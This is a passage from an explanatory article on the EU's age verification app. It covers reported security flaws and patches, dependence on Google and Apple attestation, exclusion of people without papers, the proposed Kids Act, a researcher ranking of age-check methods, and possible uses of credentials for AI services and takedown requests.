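Publishing the code also helped people find faults. Within hours of von der Leyen's presentation in April 2026, the security consultant Paul Moore showed that he could get past the app's protections in under two minutes. According to heise online's *EU age verification app*, the app stored the PIN insecurely. A user could also switch off the fingerprint or face check, and could reset the limit on wrong guesses by editing a settings file. Baptiste Robert, a French hacker, confirmed the findings. Moore predicted that the app would cause "a massive data leak".

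*The EU's Age Verification App Was Hacked in Two Minutes* (Zukas, 2026) reports that the developers patched the fault the next day. Zukas wrote the article for a company that sells VPNs and so benefits from distrust of age checks. Moore's prediction seems exaggerated, because the faults were on individual phones and the system has no central database from which a thief could copy everyone's passport, as intruders could with Discord's support tickets. The faults mattered more for the app's other purpose, checking age, because a teenager with a parent's phone could have used them to pass as an adult.

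According to the current threat model, the app makes users wait longer after each wrong PIN, and testers have confirmed this. In August, however, the Greek technology site Techmaniacs reported a researcher's claim that he had got past the app twice. The Commission maintains that the published code was never meant for the public to use unmodified, which is a fair answer only if each country makes the improvements on its list.

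### The document at the start of the chain

Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that zero-knowledge proofs still depend on an earlier identity check, where hackers can find the data. Somebody must indeed have seen a document at some point. But a bank that confirms a customer's age collects nothing new, and the passport method, if it works as specified, keeps the document and the face scan on the phone. The app also asks for a document at most a few times a year, not at every site. The Commission admits that its design cannot prevent a fake app from collecting passports from the people it fools.

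Another difficulty with the passport method is that the phone does the checking, so the issuer has to trust that it happened. Zukas describes a March 2026 analysis which found that the app could not show that the check had taken place on the user's phone. Someone with an altered copy of the app could claim to have scanned a passport and receive genuine signed statements.

The usual solution is for the phone's operating system to send the issuer a signed report that the app is genuine and nobody has tampered with the phone. On most phones this means relying on a service from Google or Apple. The passport method therefore keeps personal data from the issuer but gives two American companies some control over which phones people can use to prove their age. The issuer could instead examine the passport, but that would bring back the document collection that Kolas fears.

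### Who cannot use the app

In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a discussion on the project's public code site, a user urged the developers to drop their plan to use Google's check, which could shut out people whose phones run versions of Android without Google's software. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reports that the project has confirmed that it requires a check tied to the phone's hardware, which worries users of Linux and other alternative systems.

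The threat model, however, does not require hardware protection for the signed statements, and it lists Google's and Apple's services only as examples of how to check the app. Both accounts can be right, because checking that an app is genuine is separate from preventing someone from copying its statements to another phone. The Commission accepted some risk of copying so that people with older phones could take part. Someone with a modified phone may still fail the check on the app.

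The EFF opposes the app partly because it could shut out refugees, homeless people and others without official papers, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint*. The Commission answers that the design allows other ways to enrol, including in-person help from staff. But each country decides which ways to offer and has to offer only one. Staff also need some evidence of age, which a person with no papers may not have.

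Lueks and colleagues expect such gaps to produce a tiered system. Citizens could prove their age privately, foreign visitors might have to upload a passport to the website, and some people could not get in at all. The app would still help the first group. The others would be worse off than before only if sites had previously let them in without a check, as most social networks do today.

### A borrowed phone still passes

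A signature proves that an issuer checked an adult, but not that the adult is holding the phone. The Commission's app therefore requires its own PIN or a fingerprint or face scan, so a child who picks up an unlocked phone can't use the app straight away. When someone uses a phone to prove their age on a computer, the default method also checks that the two devices are close together, so a teenager can't pass the check by sending the on-screen code to an adult in another city.

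None of this stops an adult who sits beside a child and approves the request, or a child who knows the PIN. The threat model rates these risks as medium. The Commission considered scanning the user's face continuously but rejected it as a disproportionate invasion of everyone's privacy. Lueks and colleagues add that a check stored on a phone is easier to defeat permanently than one that a site repeats on every visit, because a child needs an adult's help only once.

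Single-use statements limit how often people can sell their proof of age. After 30 sales a seller has to get a new batch, and the issuer can limit how many batches one person receives. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken this limit, because one stored signature could support any number of proofs and nobody could tell that they came from the same phone. This would protect honest users' privacy but also hide sellers, so the system would depend more on the PIN and the check that the devices are close together.

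### What governments may ask for next

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the Kids Act, which would ban children under 13 from social media and require parents to supervise the accounts of 13- and 14-year-olds. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the act would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. If it passes, people across the EU, which has a population of 450 million, would have to prove their ages for everyday services. The app can check other age thresholds, and Denmark's version already includes 13, 15 and 16.

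Supervised accounts would require proof that an adult is responsible for a particular child, which proof of being over 18 does not establish. A parent might have to show a birth certificate or, after a separation, a court order. In many countries official documents rarely record who has custody, according to Lueks and colleagues. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in November that Germany was among the governments with doubts about these proofs. Several other governments criticised the supervised accounts, and Estonia rejected age limits. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

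Lueks and colleagues warn more broadly that software that can prove an age can also prove nationality, gender or the right to live in a country, and that no technical feature can confine it to age. Bodenkamp, a Commission official, rejected the fear that the app would end the free internet. "This is obviously not our intention," he said, according to the Luxembourg publication Paperjam, adding that the app is for services where the law already requires an age check.

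His answer is probably sincere, but the Kids Act shows how quickly the law can add to those services. Laws that require ID uploads can expand too, and they expose far more data when they do. But an easy, private check removes one of the main objections to requiring it more often. A government that would hesitate to ask every newspaper reader for a passport might still ask for a tap on the phone, and with each new requirement, people without the right phone or papers would lose access to more services.

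### How Lueks and colleagues rank the methods

In March 2026 Lueks and colleagues ranked the methods they could recommend. They argued that no method is hard to get around, since a VPN or a helpful adult gets past strict and mild checks alike. A slightly less reliable method with far fewer side effects is therefore usually the better choice.

| Preference | Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
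|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parental controls on the child's device | No identity data goes to outside companies | They work only if parents use them |
| 2 | An age check on the device, from a face or an identity document | Sites receive only the result | Sites cannot confirm the result, and Apple and Google gain power |
| 3 | A wallet that uses zero-knowledge proofs | Sites can confirm that an issuer checked the age, and it works on computers as well as phones | It is complex to build |

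They do not recommend checks like Yoti's, which an outside company carries out when the user arrives at a site, because the company can hardly avoid learning which site it is. They make an exception for a service that estimates ages from data it already holds. They think the EU's mini wallet does not meet the third preference because it does not guarantee unlinkability.

Their first choice, parental controls, puts little burden on adults but leaves many children unprotected. They cite a 2025 survey in which only about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's phones. Parental controls can also harm teenagers who need information they want to keep from their parents, such as some LGBTQ+ teenagers. The ranking makes most sense for services where failing to identify a child does limited harm.

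Lueks and colleagues make an exception for pornography. Where criminal law forbids sites to show it to minors, they consider credentials the minimum, because parental controls give the site no evidence that anyone checked the visitor's age. They also want laws to require specific protections, including a ban on sites or issuers being able to link a person's visits, because companies can claim to follow a vaguer principle such as "data minimisation" while collecting a great deal of data.

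### Proof for AI services and takedown requests

If the Kids Act extends age checks to AI services, an adult whom ChatGPT wrongly classifies as a teenager could use the app to prove they are over 18 instead of sending Persona a selfie. That would work well, since OpenAI only needs to know the user's age group.

Access to the most capable models is a harder case because OpenAI and Anthropic want to recognise banned customers who come back, and proof that someone is over 18 does not help with that. The Commission's specification mentions pseudonyms that differ from one service to another, and a credential with a lasting pseudonym could in principle let a company block someone without knowing their name. The credential could not show whether that person was on a sanctions list unless an issuer had also checked this and signed the result. Neither the Commission nor Lueks and colleagues propose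 using credentials this way, and Anthropic currently refuses digital IDs.

None of these sources suggests a credential for takedown requests. A woman who wants an intimate picture removed needs to show that she is the person in it, and no bank or passport office has checked that, so none could sign a statement about it. Hash matching already lets her keep the picture on her own device. An age credential could at most add proof that she is an adult, which StopNCII now accepts on her word.
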